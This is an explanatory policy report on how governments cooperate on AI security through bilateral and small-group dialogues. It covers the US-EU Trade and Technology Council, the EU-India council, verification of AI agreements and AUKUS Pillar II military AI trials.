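# International AI Security Cooperation through Bilateral and Small-Group Technology Dialogues

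## What technology dialogues are and how they differ from treaty forums

A technology dialogue is a standing or repeated channel in which governments discuss technology policy, usually without the power to make binding law. Ministers or officials meet, compare what they are doing, sometimes agree on a joint statement or project, and then act under their own laws. Since the early 2020s, governments have moved a good deal of their work on artificial intelligence (AI), security and defence into such dialogues.

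In treaty forums, diplomats from many states discuss the same subject under formal rules of procedure and try to write a text that will legally bind those states once they ratify it. The work is slow. States have been discussing autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) for more than a decade, and Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that states were still deeply divided at the end of 2025 over whether new rules are needed.

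### Four sizes of forum

Forums differ first in how many states take part and who may join. A bilateral forum has two parties, and the European Union (EU) counts as one, as in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council. A minilateral forum brings together a few states, usually three to six, for a shared purpose. One example is AUKUS, the defence technology partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *What is the Future of Strategic Minilateralism in the Indo-Pacific?* attributes the appeal of such groups to their practical focus and to the slowness of the large organisations they work around.

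A plurilateral forum is a larger group of willing states. It may be open to some states or to all, but not every state takes part. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are an example, since each government that attends chooses whether to endorse the closing declaration. A multilateral forum is open to all states, or to all parties to a broad treaty, and has formal rules of procedure. An example is the United Nations (UN) talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately.

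Officials use terms such as "multilateral" loosely. The European Commission lists the G7, a club of seven large industrial democracies, among its "multilateral" channels, alongside the UN. The G7 is not multilateral in the stricter sense, because no state can join it by right.

The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* (2026) contrasts small, flexible groups with the near-universal institutions that states built after the Second World War. But Global Policy's *The Era of Tech Minilaterals is Here* notes that many small technology groups have no secretariat or common budget, which makes it harder to fund work or retain lessons from earlier meetings.

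### Three meanings of "AI security"

Governments use the phrase "AI security" for three problems that have little in common beyond the technology.

Military AI is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, propose targets, steer drones or plan supplies. States discuss rules for it mostly in multilateral and plurilateral forums, because limiting one's own weapons makes little sense unless rivals accept the limit too. Allies build it together in bilateral and minilateral partnerships, since they already trust one another with secrets.

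In cyber security, attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses, and defenders use it to find and repair them. Attackers can also break into or corrupt AI systems themselves. Small groups of national cyber agencies do much of the practical work. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* credits the UN with closing several gaps in the rules, and says small coalitions of like-minded states play an important part in setting norms.

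Governments control chips and models largely through trade and industrial policy. The main legal tool is the export control, a law requiring a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the United States was controlling exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. Each government issues licences under its own law, so governments coordinate bilaterally or in small supply-chain coalitions. A universal forum could hardly coordinate these controls, since its members would include the states they target.

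The three overlap in practice. The same chips can train a translation model or a military targeting model, and a cyber agency that warns about model theft is also protecting technology that export controls are meant to keep in the country.

### Treaties and political commitments

A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. A political commitment is a government's public promise with no legal force. In June 2026, a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, drafted a definition that reflects this difference. According to the committee's chair (Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*), it defines a non-binding agreement as a written agreement that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law.

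Even the word "agreement" is disputed. The United States objects to it in *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, a submission to the same Commission, because drafters reserve "agree", "shall" and "entry into force" for binding texts. It prefers "instrument" or "arrangement". The committee kept "agreement" anyway. In a communiqué, "shall" probably signals a legally binding commitment, while "will" or "intend to" probably signals a non-binding one.

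The two also differ in the domestic approval they require. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting and then ratification by the president. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) cites an estimate that such treaties make up less than 7 percent of American international agreements since the Second World War era. Most of the rest are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law but do not go to the Senate for consent. The executive can make a political commitment without any approval from Congress, which is much of its appeal for officials in a technology dialogue who want a result by the next ministerial meeting.

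Some forms of cooperation still require a legally binding agreement. The US government's examples include cooperation that allocates intellectual property, obliges partners to share costs, or gives one state's staff immunity on another's soil. A joint weapons programme probably needs some of these terms, while a statement of principles on military AI needs none of them.

A promise without legal force can still influence governments. The Congressional Research Service points to moral and political incentives to comply, and to non-binding texts that later served as drafts for binding ones. But if a president makes a commitment alone, the next president can drop it without anyone else's approval. Treaties offer more protection against this, but they can still collapse, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did in 2019 after having removed a whole class of American and Soviet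 missiles.

Political commitments are also harder for the public to see. A 2022 amendment to US law requires the State Department to send Congress the text of the more significant ones. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy among the reported texts. But the law exempts instruments concluded under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. AI commitments between two defence ministries may therefore never become public.

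### The consensus rule

Under a consensus rule, the chair proposes a text and asks whether anyone objects. There is no vote, and any participant can block the text by objecting. The expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works this way. The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority, but those resolutions do not by themselves make binding law on weapons.

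The consensus rule shapes a text long before anyone formally objects. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 most states in the CCW talks wanted to drop the word "lethal" from the description of the weapons under discussion, while China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it. The majority could have deleted the word by vote, but because the talks required consensus, the group looked for an extra sentence that both sides could accept. The rule's appeal is that any text adopted has no declared opponent among the participating military powers.

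The sponsors of the convention that bans cluster munitions, by contrast, left the CCW in 2007, gave themselves two years and allowed voting. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) count 111 states that joined, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

Like treaty forums, small dialogues mostly act by consensus. Vetoes are less of a problem for them because the members chose one another, and a government that dislikes a project can often let the others go ahead without it.

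### Verification, and why software resists it

Verification is how one party checks that another keeps its promise. It usually works by detecting violations, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). It is rarer than outsiders tend to assume. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provide. In the strictest group, an independent body has rights of access, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Other agreements rely on unchecked self-reporting by states or only let the parties raise concerns. Nearly 40 percent provide no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

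Verification has worked where inspectors had something to measure. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the solution, a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

Inspectors at a nuclear plant can establish how far its operators have enriched their uranium, but in an AI data centre, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), they would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted computation from forbidden. BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* stresses that an update can also change what a weapon does without visibly altering its hardware. Inspectors cannot settle the question by examining the model itself either,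 because methods for reading the inner workings of a neural network do not yet produce evidence that experts across the field would accept as conclusive, according to Fujimoto and Benz.

Most proposals therefore go after the chips, which are physical and countable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one approach, a compute threshold: the parties fix an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and verify everything above it. Baker and colleagues divide the work in two. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of the chips are what the state claims, and also that there are no undeclared uses, such as a hidden data centre. They describe six ways of doing this:

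- security features inside the chips
- taps on the connections between chips
- sensors that record, for example, how much power a data centre draws
- protected whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, but their results would be uncertain. The methods that rely on devices often need technology that nobody has yet built or tested under attack.

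Physical inspection of data centres is possible today, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because they think generous access can often substitute for missing technology. Whether rival states would grant that access is a hard political question.

All of this works better for the training of very large models than for weapons. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers thousands of high-end chips running for months. A program that picks out vehicles for a drone can run on far less hardware and be copied in moments. Governments that cannot check one another often settle for confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification or information exchange that lower the risk of misreading another state.

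### Why military AI falls between forums

General laws on AI tend to leave out the armed forces. The clearest case is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Article 2(3), which Verfassungsblog quotes, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. The Act's *Recital 24* explains that the EU's founding treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state, and that lawmakers considered public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

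The exemption depends on a system's purpose, not its technology. An army that adapts a commercial product for defence is outside the Act. The Act applies if the police then use that system for their own work, and it also covers products sold for both military and civilian use. According to Verfassungsblog, it is doubtful that anyone can clearly separate national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the defence exemption.

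The EU leaves military AI to international law, where no single forum covers all of it. The CCW talks deal with autonomy in weapons, and Arguello observes that the broader AI instruments do not fully address the operational and procurement problems of armed forces. There is a great deal of military software that neither fully covers. When the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities reported 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues, citing a Military Times investigation, say the likely cause was that the Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, had outdated data that still listed the site as a military compound. Software that informs a human decision to strike is not an autonomous weapon as the term is used in the CCW talks, and as a purely military system it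 would also fall outside a law like the AI Act.

Defence bodies seldom fill the gap, because they exist to build capability or plan operations and have little reason to write rules for everyone else. AUKUS is a typical example, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs describes as focused on deterrence through shared technology, with little interest in shaping the wider regional order. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) calls the result a patchwork, in which some military uses of AI fall under several frameworks and others under none, and states face no penalty for ignoring the voluntary principles.

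### Five questions to ask of any forum

A council of trade ministers and a UN weapons conference have little in common on paper. Five questions make it possible to compare them.

1. Who takes part? The number of states matters less than whether the ones that build and use the technology are among them, and whether they send people with authority over it.
2. What can the forum decide? Some can only exchange views, while others can issue a joint text, pay for a project or negotiate a treaty.
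3. What binds the members? It may be a treaty, a contract, each state's own law, or nothing beyond a public promise.
4. How does anyone check compliance? Inspection and self-reporting are possible answers, and so is "nobody does".
5. Does it survive a change of government? A forum may rest on a statute, a budget and permanent staff, or on the interest of the leaders who started it.

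## The US-EU Trade and Technology Council

The US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC) depended on the leaders who started it. US President Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), launched it at a summit in Brussels on 15 June 2021, hoping to repair relations after the first Trump administration. No treaty or act of Congress established it. In *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress had no formal role in approving the TTC's results, and asks how durable or enforceable they could be without a basis in US law.

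### Ministers, officials and ten working groups

On the American side, the secretaries of state and commerce and the US Trade Representative chaired the council. Their counterparts were two vice-presidents of the Commission, Margrethe Vestager for competition policy and Valdis Dombrovskis for trade. The ministers set priorities and announced results. Between meetings, officials from the relevant departments on each side ran ten working groups, which the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council* lists:

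1. technology standards
2. climate and clean technology
3. secure supply chains
4. security and competitiveness of information and communications technology
5. data governance and technology platforms
6. misuse of technology threatening security and human rights
7. export controls
8. investment screening
9. small firms' access to digital technology
10. global trade challenges

The founding agenda put AI in the technology standards group, one of ten, rather than in a group of its own. Most of the AI work that followed concerned measurement, vocabulary and compatibility.

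The ministers met six times. The table lists the results related to AI or security, mostly from the European Commission's factsheet *EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021-2024)* (2024).

| Meeting | AI | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, September 2021 | Joint principles on AI | Joint principles on export controls and investment screening |
| Paris-Saclay, May 2022 | System for following the work of international standards bodies | Export controls against Russia |
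| College Park, Maryland, December 2022 | Roadmap on trustworthy AI; study of AI's effect on the workforce | Early warning of chip shortages |
| Luleå, Sweden, May 2023 | First work on a G7 code of conduct for AI | Common standard for identifying foreign information manipulation |
| Washington, January 2024 | Endorsement of the G7 code | First use of the chip early-warning system |
| Leuven, Belgium, April 2024 | Dialogue between AI Office and AI Safety Institute; revised list of AI terms | Recommendations on protecting human rights defenders online |

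The Washington meeting ended without a joint statement, and each side issued its own summary. The Leuven meeting, which Secretary of State Antony Blinken had already called the "capstone", was the last before the US election of November 2024.

### The AI documents

In December 2022, ministers adopted the Council's main AI document, a joint roadmap on tools for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and for managing its risks. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, while the United States relied mostly on voluntary guidance, so a company selling in both markets might have had to prove the same thing twice. With shared measurement tools, the company could run a single test of how often its system makes errors and use the result in both markets, even if EU and US laws set different limits.

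In their joint statement from Leuven, the US and the EU called the roadmap essential to "minimize divergence as appropriate" between their systems (White House, 2024). The words "as appropriate" let each side decide how much divergence it wanted. The roadmap gave officials a work programme but changed no law, and the two systems then diverged anyway. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) recounts how the EU adopted the AI Act and the second Trump administration undid Biden's tentative steps toward regulation.

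Officials also drew up a list of AI terms with agreed definitions, and published a revised version at Leuven after consulting companies and other outsiders. The list is useful because engineers and lawyers use words such as "bias" differently, and people drafting a technical standard together have to agree early on what such words mean. But the list has no legal force, and a European regulator deciding whether a product counts as an AI system uses the definition in the AI Act.

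In January 2023 the two sides signed an administrative arrangement, a working agreement between departments, on AI research for the public good. US science agencies and Commission departments jointly staffed its working groups. By April 2024 the groups on extreme weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction had defined "critical milestones for deliverables", meaning they had planned their work but had no finished tools to announce. The White House text mentions only "constructive progress" on health and agriculture. The arrangement got scientists from both sides working on the same problems, but few of those problems had much to do with security.

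The dialogue that ministers announced at Leuven connected two new bodies. The European AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute studied and tested advanced models but could not regulate them. The heads of the two bodies had already briefed each other on their mandates. The dialogue was meant to let their scientists regularly exchange information on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), potential risks and future trends. It did not commit either body to test models jointly or to accept the other's results. Within ten months a new US administration had taken office, and the two bodies' later joint work ran mostly through a wider international network.

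The council probably had its widest influence on AI through the G7. At Luleå the two sides began work on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced models. The G7 took up the idea and endorsed a code. At Leuven the two sides encouraged American and European developers to apply it, though companies remain free not to. The European Commission cites this as an example of the council serving as a "springboard" for larger forums.

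Outside assessments of the council were less favorable than official ones. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?* (2024) found few groundbreaking results but valued the council as a bridge between ministers and working officials on the two sides. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress and business groups worried that the council was producing talk instead of action, while others replied that relationships take several meetings to build. The council's record on AI supports both views. Officials got to know their counterparts and the terms they used, but nothing the council did on AI required a government or company to change its behavior.

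### Russia, investment and the misuse of technology

The council's export-control group was only a few months old when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. An export ban works poorly if only one large supplier imposes it, because the buyer turns to another. Officials therefore had to match the American and European lists of banned goods and keep them matched as the war went on.

By 2024 the US and the EU were regularly telling each other which export licences they had granted or refused, and had set up a platform for sharing this information. They also kept a common list of high-priority items, the goods they most wanted to keep from Russia's arms makers. Calcara and Meyers give microelectronics and computer-controlled machine tools as examples. To stop these goods from reaching Russia by other routes, the two sides approached third countries and gave some of them secure software for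 processing licences.

The European Commission, assessing its own work, describes the controls as "agreed in record time". But the Congressional Research Service also credits the council with a key role, and the think tank CEPA counts joint action on Russia among the council's main results. Both sides badly wanted to act and would surely have found another channel without the council. The council provided officials who already knew one another and had export controls on their agenda.

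The Wassenaar Arrangement is a larger forum, in which 42 states coordinate controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Russia is a member and decisions require consensus. Calcara and Meyers describe the arrangement as unable to take decisions since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States and the EU could coordinate against Russia in the council because Russia had no seat there.

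The council had worked well against Russia, but cooperation on China was harder. CEPA credits the council with helping the two sides agree to "derisk" their economies from China rather than "decouple" from it. That gave them a shared slogan, but the Congressional Research Service suggests that disagreement over the right approach may have limited what the council did. Despite the dialogue, Washington directly pressured the Netherlands over the most sensitive item, the machines that print circuits onto advanced chips, whose leading maker, ASML, is Dutch. Washington reportedly proposed using a rule that lets the United States control foreign products made with American technology.

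Governments screen foreign investment to stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a sensitive company. The council mostly helped screening officials learn from one another. They identified some best practices, planned a shared collection of materials for screening staff and helped countries in the Western Balkans set up their own systems. They also shared information about outbound investment, where the worry is that American or European money will help a rival develop critical technology. The US government and the individual EU states still decided for themselves which deals to block.

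The work on misuse of technology concerned the protection of civilians online. It dealt with internet shutdowns, unlawful surveillance and attacks on human rights defenders, and its main product at Leuven was ten recommendations to online platforms. The two sides also used a common method to detect foreign information manipulation and warned that deepfakes could help spread it.

The early-warning arrangement for chips proved useful after China's 2023 restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. At Leuven the two sides extended it for three years, along with an arrangement for telling each other about chip subsidies, so both formally outlasted the ministerial meetings.

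### Why military AI stayed off the table

No defence minister chaired the council, and none of its ten groups dealt with armed forces, partly because the EU's powers are limited. The Commission has strong powers over trade and competition, the portfolios of its two co-chairs, but national governments remain responsible for national security. Member states defend this division even where security overlaps with trade. Calcara and Meyers report that some have declared that "the Commission has no role to play" in export controls. With its authority over exports in dispute, the Commission could hardly have promised the United States anything about how European armies use AI.

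The allies could also discuss military AI in NATO, to which the United States and 23 of the 27 EU states belong. NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021, weeks after the Pittsburgh meeting, that includes principles for responsible military use. Washington probably saw little reason to reopen those questions with the Commission, especially since NATO also includes Britain, Canada, Norway and Turkey.

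### No seventh meeting

Official pages show no ministerial meeting since Leuven. The European Commission's timeline ends with that meeting, on 4–5 April 2024, and in March 2026 the page still listed Blinken and his American colleagues as co-chairs, more than a year after they had left office. The Office of the US Trade Representative has moved its copy of the Leuven text, *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), to an archive it no longer updates.

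In April 2026, after several days of talks in Washington, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the Trump administration had little interest in reviving the council (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026, *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*). He said it did not want a "formal structure" and preferred direct talks on particular issues. The two sides stopped holding meetings of the council, but neither appears to have formally dissolved it.

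Šefčovič was instead discussing a "digital dialogue" with Washington, which would have a quite different purpose. The Trump administration wants the EU to relax its laws on illegal online content and on the market power of large platforms, and had made this a condition for lowering its 50 percent tariff on European steel and aluminium. The old council had largely avoided this dispute. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that the council did not explicitly cover several issues, including the EU's new digital rules. Avoiding the dispute made the council's meetings easier, but left it with little to offer an administration whose main complaint was about those rules.

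US and EU ministers still talk outside the Trade and Technology Council. On 30 November 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined EU trade ministers by video to discuss transatlantic trade, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). He was a guest at a meeting of the EU's own ministers, which is separate from the Trade and Technology Council despite the similar name.

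Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, sees a turning point in early 2026, when the White House tried to annex Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark. He finds that the two sides have moved closer on AI governance, children's safety online and competition in app stores, yet he calls cooperation in such areas one of the current "non-starters". The Greenland dispute helps to explain why nothing comparable has replaced the council, but not why the council stopped, since by then it had not met for almost two years.

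### Three barriers and a smaller substitute

In April 2026, Calcara and Meyers wrote that the council was "unlikely to return in its previous form" and named three barriers to cooperation on AI and national security.

American policy is hard to predict. The United States uses export controls to deny technology to rivals, favour American industry and win concessions in trade talks, and these aims conflict. In April 2025 the administration banned sales of one Nvidia chip to China, and by July it had reversed the ban, reportedly in return for 15 percent of the revenue. European governments fear that Washington and Beijing could make a deal without them that changes the rules for Europe too.

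The United States openly treats China as a threat, but EU member states disagree about how far to treat it as one. Without a common position, the EU struggles to use its leverage, which includes ASML's machines and the German lenses inside them.

Calcara and Meyers find that the United States, under Biden as well as Trump, also gives little weight to its allies' interests and tends to see them as "export destinations". Biden's rule on AI chip exports, since withdrawn, put Greece, Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states under stricter licensing than other EU members. This example counts against the council, because the rule split the EU's single market even though the council had an export-control group and years of practice in coordinating on Russia.

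Calcara and Meyers consider a grand agreement out of reach and instead suggest regular policy talks, formal or informal, so that neither side surprises the other. Officials could work through possible crises together, including how to respond if China retaliates, and involve companies earlier. A small informal group on AI export controls could share information, watch for chips diverted to forbidden buyers and align enforcement in particular sectors. Calcara and Meyers would start with legacy chips, which are older and simpler, because manufacturers on both sides fear a flood of Chinese products. In the long run they favour a club that might include Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They do not regard Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, as a genuine forum for EU-US dialogue, and Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) suggests that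 winning European support for it remains difficult.

Some of this would revive work the council had already begun. At Leuven, the two sides promised to share market information on legacy chips and to consult each other on planned actions. A small group without ministers or a long communiqué would be easier to keep going, and it would suit an administration that dislikes formal structures. It would do less about unpredictability, because a president could still change the policy in a deal with Beijing and surprise European officials who meet their American colleagues every month. Those colleagues may be just as surprised.

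### The EU-India council

Von der Leyen and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced an EU-India Trade and Technology Council in New Delhi on 25 April 2022, and it began work on 6 February 2023. The European Commission's *Key outcomes second EU-India Trade and Technology Council* notes that the council was India's first with any partner. Its design closely followed that of the US-EU council. In the launch statement, reprinted in India Education Diary's *EU-India*, the two leaders promised political direction from the top and a structure to "operationalise political decisions", almost the same phrase the Commission uses for the US-EU council.

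The EU-India Trade and Technology Council is smaller than the US-EU council, with three working groups instead of ten. One covers strategic technologies, digital governance and connectivity, including AI. The others deal with clean technology and with trade, investment and supply chains. Ministers met in Brussels in May 2023 and in New Delhi in February 2025, where they agreed to meet again within a year. The next meeting took place in Brussels on 15 July 2026, more than sixteen months later.

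The EU-India council's AI results resemble those of the transatlantic council. In 2025 the European AI Office and the India AI Mission, the Indian government's national AI programme, agreed to exchange information on open research questions and to cooperate on large language models, according to the *Joint statement on the second meeting of the EU-India Trade and Technology* (2025) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. They also planned joint tools for ethical and responsible AI. The statement allocates about €60 million to joint research on battery recycling, marine plastic and hydrogen from waste, but includes no figure for AI.

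The India-EU council does less on security than the US-EU one. The two sides have compared practices in investment screening, but India did not join the Western sanctions on Russia, so there is no counterpart to the joint US-EU export controls. Defence is again handled outside the council. In January 2026 the EU and India agreed on a separate Security and Defence Partnership. The *Brief on India-EU Bilateral Relations* (2026), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, describes it as covering defence industry and technology as well as cyber threats. The EU can therefore discuss defence with an outside power when both want to, which suggests that its limited legal powers were only part of the reason the US-EU council left out military AI. Unlike India, the US can also discuss such matters with Europeans through NATO.

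The EU-India council is still active. At the July 2026 meeting the two sides called it a "central platform" and agreed to open talks on India's association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. They also promised to finish upgrading the council by the end of the year, according to *EU and India strengthen strategic partnership with third Trade and Technology Council*, a copy of the Commission's press release on the Dutch site 1848. The two sides concluded negotiations on a free trade agreement in January 2026, which gives their ministers another reason to keep meeting. But Modi and von der Leyen, who founded the council, are both still in office, so it has not yet gone through a change of government like the one after which the US-EU council it was modelled on stopped meeting.

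## AUKUS Pillar II: building military AI together

AUKUS has survived the kind of political change that ended the US-EU council's meetings. Scott Morrison, Boris Johnson and Joe Biden announced the partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States in September 2021. The governing party has since changed in all three countries, and the second Trump administration reviewed the partnership before deciding to continue. AUKUS also has more money at stake than a council of ministers. By mid-2026 Australia had planned A$3.9 billion in down payments on a submarine construction yard, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore* (2026), and British industry was building the first four reactors for a new class of submarine.

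### Submarines and everything else

Pillar I of AUKUS is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered, conventionally armed submarines. American and British submarines are due to start rotating through HMAS Stirling, a naval base near Perth, in 2027. The Pentagon has chosen the USS Colorado to go first, as Ceder (2026) reports in *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*. Australia plans to then buy American Virginia-class submarines, probably three used ones, and to build its own from a joint British-Australian design for delivery in the early 2040s.

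Pillar II covers other military technology. The Australian Department of Defence lists six areas: quantum technology, advanced cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare, autonomy and AI, and hypersonic missiles and defences against them. Unlike Pillar I, which has a single main product and a timetable of decades, Pillar II consists of many smaller projects meant to reach the armed forces within a few years. Each government funds these projects largely through its own defence budget. A council co-chaired by the three countries' deputy military chiefs looks for problems all three forces share.

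### The trials from 2023 to 2026

Much of the early AI work fell under a programme called Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT). Its first trial took place in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. A mixed group of drones and ground vehicles had to find and track military targets in real time. Janes lists two types of drone, the Blue Bear Ghost and the Insitu CT220, along with Challenger 2 tanks, Warrior armoured vehicles and a Viking robotic ground vehicle. The trial also used an old Eastern Bloc troop carrier, probably as a target.

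The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) reports that at Upavon, engineers retrained AI models while the drones were flying, and the three countries exchanged models and ran them on one another's aircraft, both for the first time. Retraining matters because a model trained to recognise one set of vehicles may miss one it has never seen. According to Forces News, the aim was to improve performance against known targets and to add new ones as they appeared.

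After a second demonstration in South Australia that October, the three defence ministers said RAAIT was for protecting forces, precision targeting and surveillance. They hoped to bring it into national programmes in 2024, according to their *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023).

In 2024 the partners took RAAIT to Project Convergence, a large American-led experiment with new military technology. Aircraft from the three countries flew together while a team on the ground worked on models that detected targets for simulated strikes. EX2's *ADF enhances AI on Project Convergence Capstone 4* describes the partners as "sequencing" their algorithms, which presumably means the output of one program fed the next. Officials were most pleased about the data, because the partners were no longer training their systems only on information from US operations. After a later RAAIT demonstration,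 Britain's defence laboratory reported "significant improvements" since Upavon, according to Janes, but added that the technology would go onto national platforms only once proven.

The next big test was Talisman Sabre, an exercise in Australia in July 2025. The partners put RAAIT software on autonomous aircraft, vehicles and vessels and used them to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland. They again simulated the strikes. In separate work with Japan, the partners used sound to send orders to a large underwater vehicle, so it did not have to surface to receive them.

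The 2026 exercises put more weight on connecting equipment from different countries:

- **March, Salisbury Plain, England.** The partners flew drones and passed their sensor data through a shared command hub in near real time, according to the Australian Department of Defence.
- **July, Hawaii.** At the RIMPAC naval exercise, an autonomous underwater vehicle, the HUGIN Superior, and a remotely operated one searched part of the exercise area. Australian and American acoustic equipment also exchanged signals through a relay called Rock Lobster. Naval Today's *Australia and US test subsea and seabed warfare capabilities* (2026) calls the tests successful, though an Australian communications specialist said they had also shown where the links could improve.
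- **September, Scotland.** Excalibur, a 12-metre British uncrewed submarine, fired an American Mk 48 torpedo, the first time either country had launched a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel. It was an exercise torpedo, and the purpose was to prove the mechanical, electrical and software connections, as Allison (2026) explains in *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*.
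- **October, San Diego.** At Maritime Big Play-Pacific, the partners tested crewed and uncrewed vessels together in hunting submarines, seabed warfare and resupply under threat. Britain contributed 13 uncrewed surface vehicles and four underwater gliders, according to Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026).

Nearly all of these accounts come from the governments and companies that ran the trials. They report what the systems managed to do but give no error rates, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the AI worked.

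### An algorithm on a patrol aircraft

The clearest example of jointly built AI comes from Talisman Sabre, where the partners ran their algorithms on an Australian P-8A for the first time. The P-8A is a maritime patrol aircraft that Boeing developed from its 737 airliner. It hunts submarines partly with sonobuoys, floating sensors that the crew drops into the sea. In outline, the process works like this:

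1. The crew drops a pattern of buoys over the area where a submarine may be.
2. The buoys pick up underwater sound, including ships, waves and animals, and radio it to the aircraft.
3. The algorithm searches the incoming data for patterns that suggest a submarine, such as the steady hum of machinery.
4. The operators examine what it has found and decide what to do next, for instance whether to drop more buoys.

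The software helps crews handle more audio than they can listen to at once. The Australian Department of Defence reports that with it, the forces could locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone, but does not say how much faster.

All three countries fly the P-8A, so the aircraft itself posed little difficulty. The algorithms analyse data from each country's sonobuoys, which must have required the partners to share a good deal. The details are classified, but some requirements follow from the task. The developers needed to know how each country's buoys encode and transmit sound. They also needed recordings to train and test the software, preferably labelled to show which contained a submarine. Navies guard such recordings closely because they reveal what a navy can hear and sometimes where it was listening. Australia also needed the finished model, permission to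 run it, and enough test results to trust it on a working aircraft.

The partners may not have pooled all their raw data. At Project Convergence, a Pentagon official talked about wanting to "federate" AI across the coalition, which could mean that each country trains on its own data and shares the resulting model. That would protect the recordings better than pooling them, though a trained model can still reveal information about its training data.

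### Trade without licences

Export controls used to restrict this kind of sharing, even between close allies. In 2024 the three governments created exemptions for most military and dual-use goods, technology and services that approved companies and research bodies trade among themselves. An Australian exporter can now register as an authorised user and notify the government of what it intends to send, instead of applying for a permit.

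David Nockels, the official in charge of Pillar II in Australia, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* in June 2026 that about 620 Australian organisations had registered for the scheme and had sent nearly 2,500 notifications. He said Australian exports under the exemptions had passed A$460 million.

The exemptions do not cover items on the Excluded Technology List. Nockels called the list a remaining barrier, and in May 2026 the three defence ministers promised to narrow it. Australia is also lobbying the US Congress over items controlled under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles and large drones. Australia hopes to get a change into the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027.

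Even a complete exemption would solve only part of the problem for AI, because it would not declassify recordings, give foreign engineers security clearances or connect military networks. Companies told Nockels's department that cyber security accreditation, the official approval of their computer systems for sensitive work, was among the most pressing barriers. In June 2026 the three governments were still looking for practical fixes.

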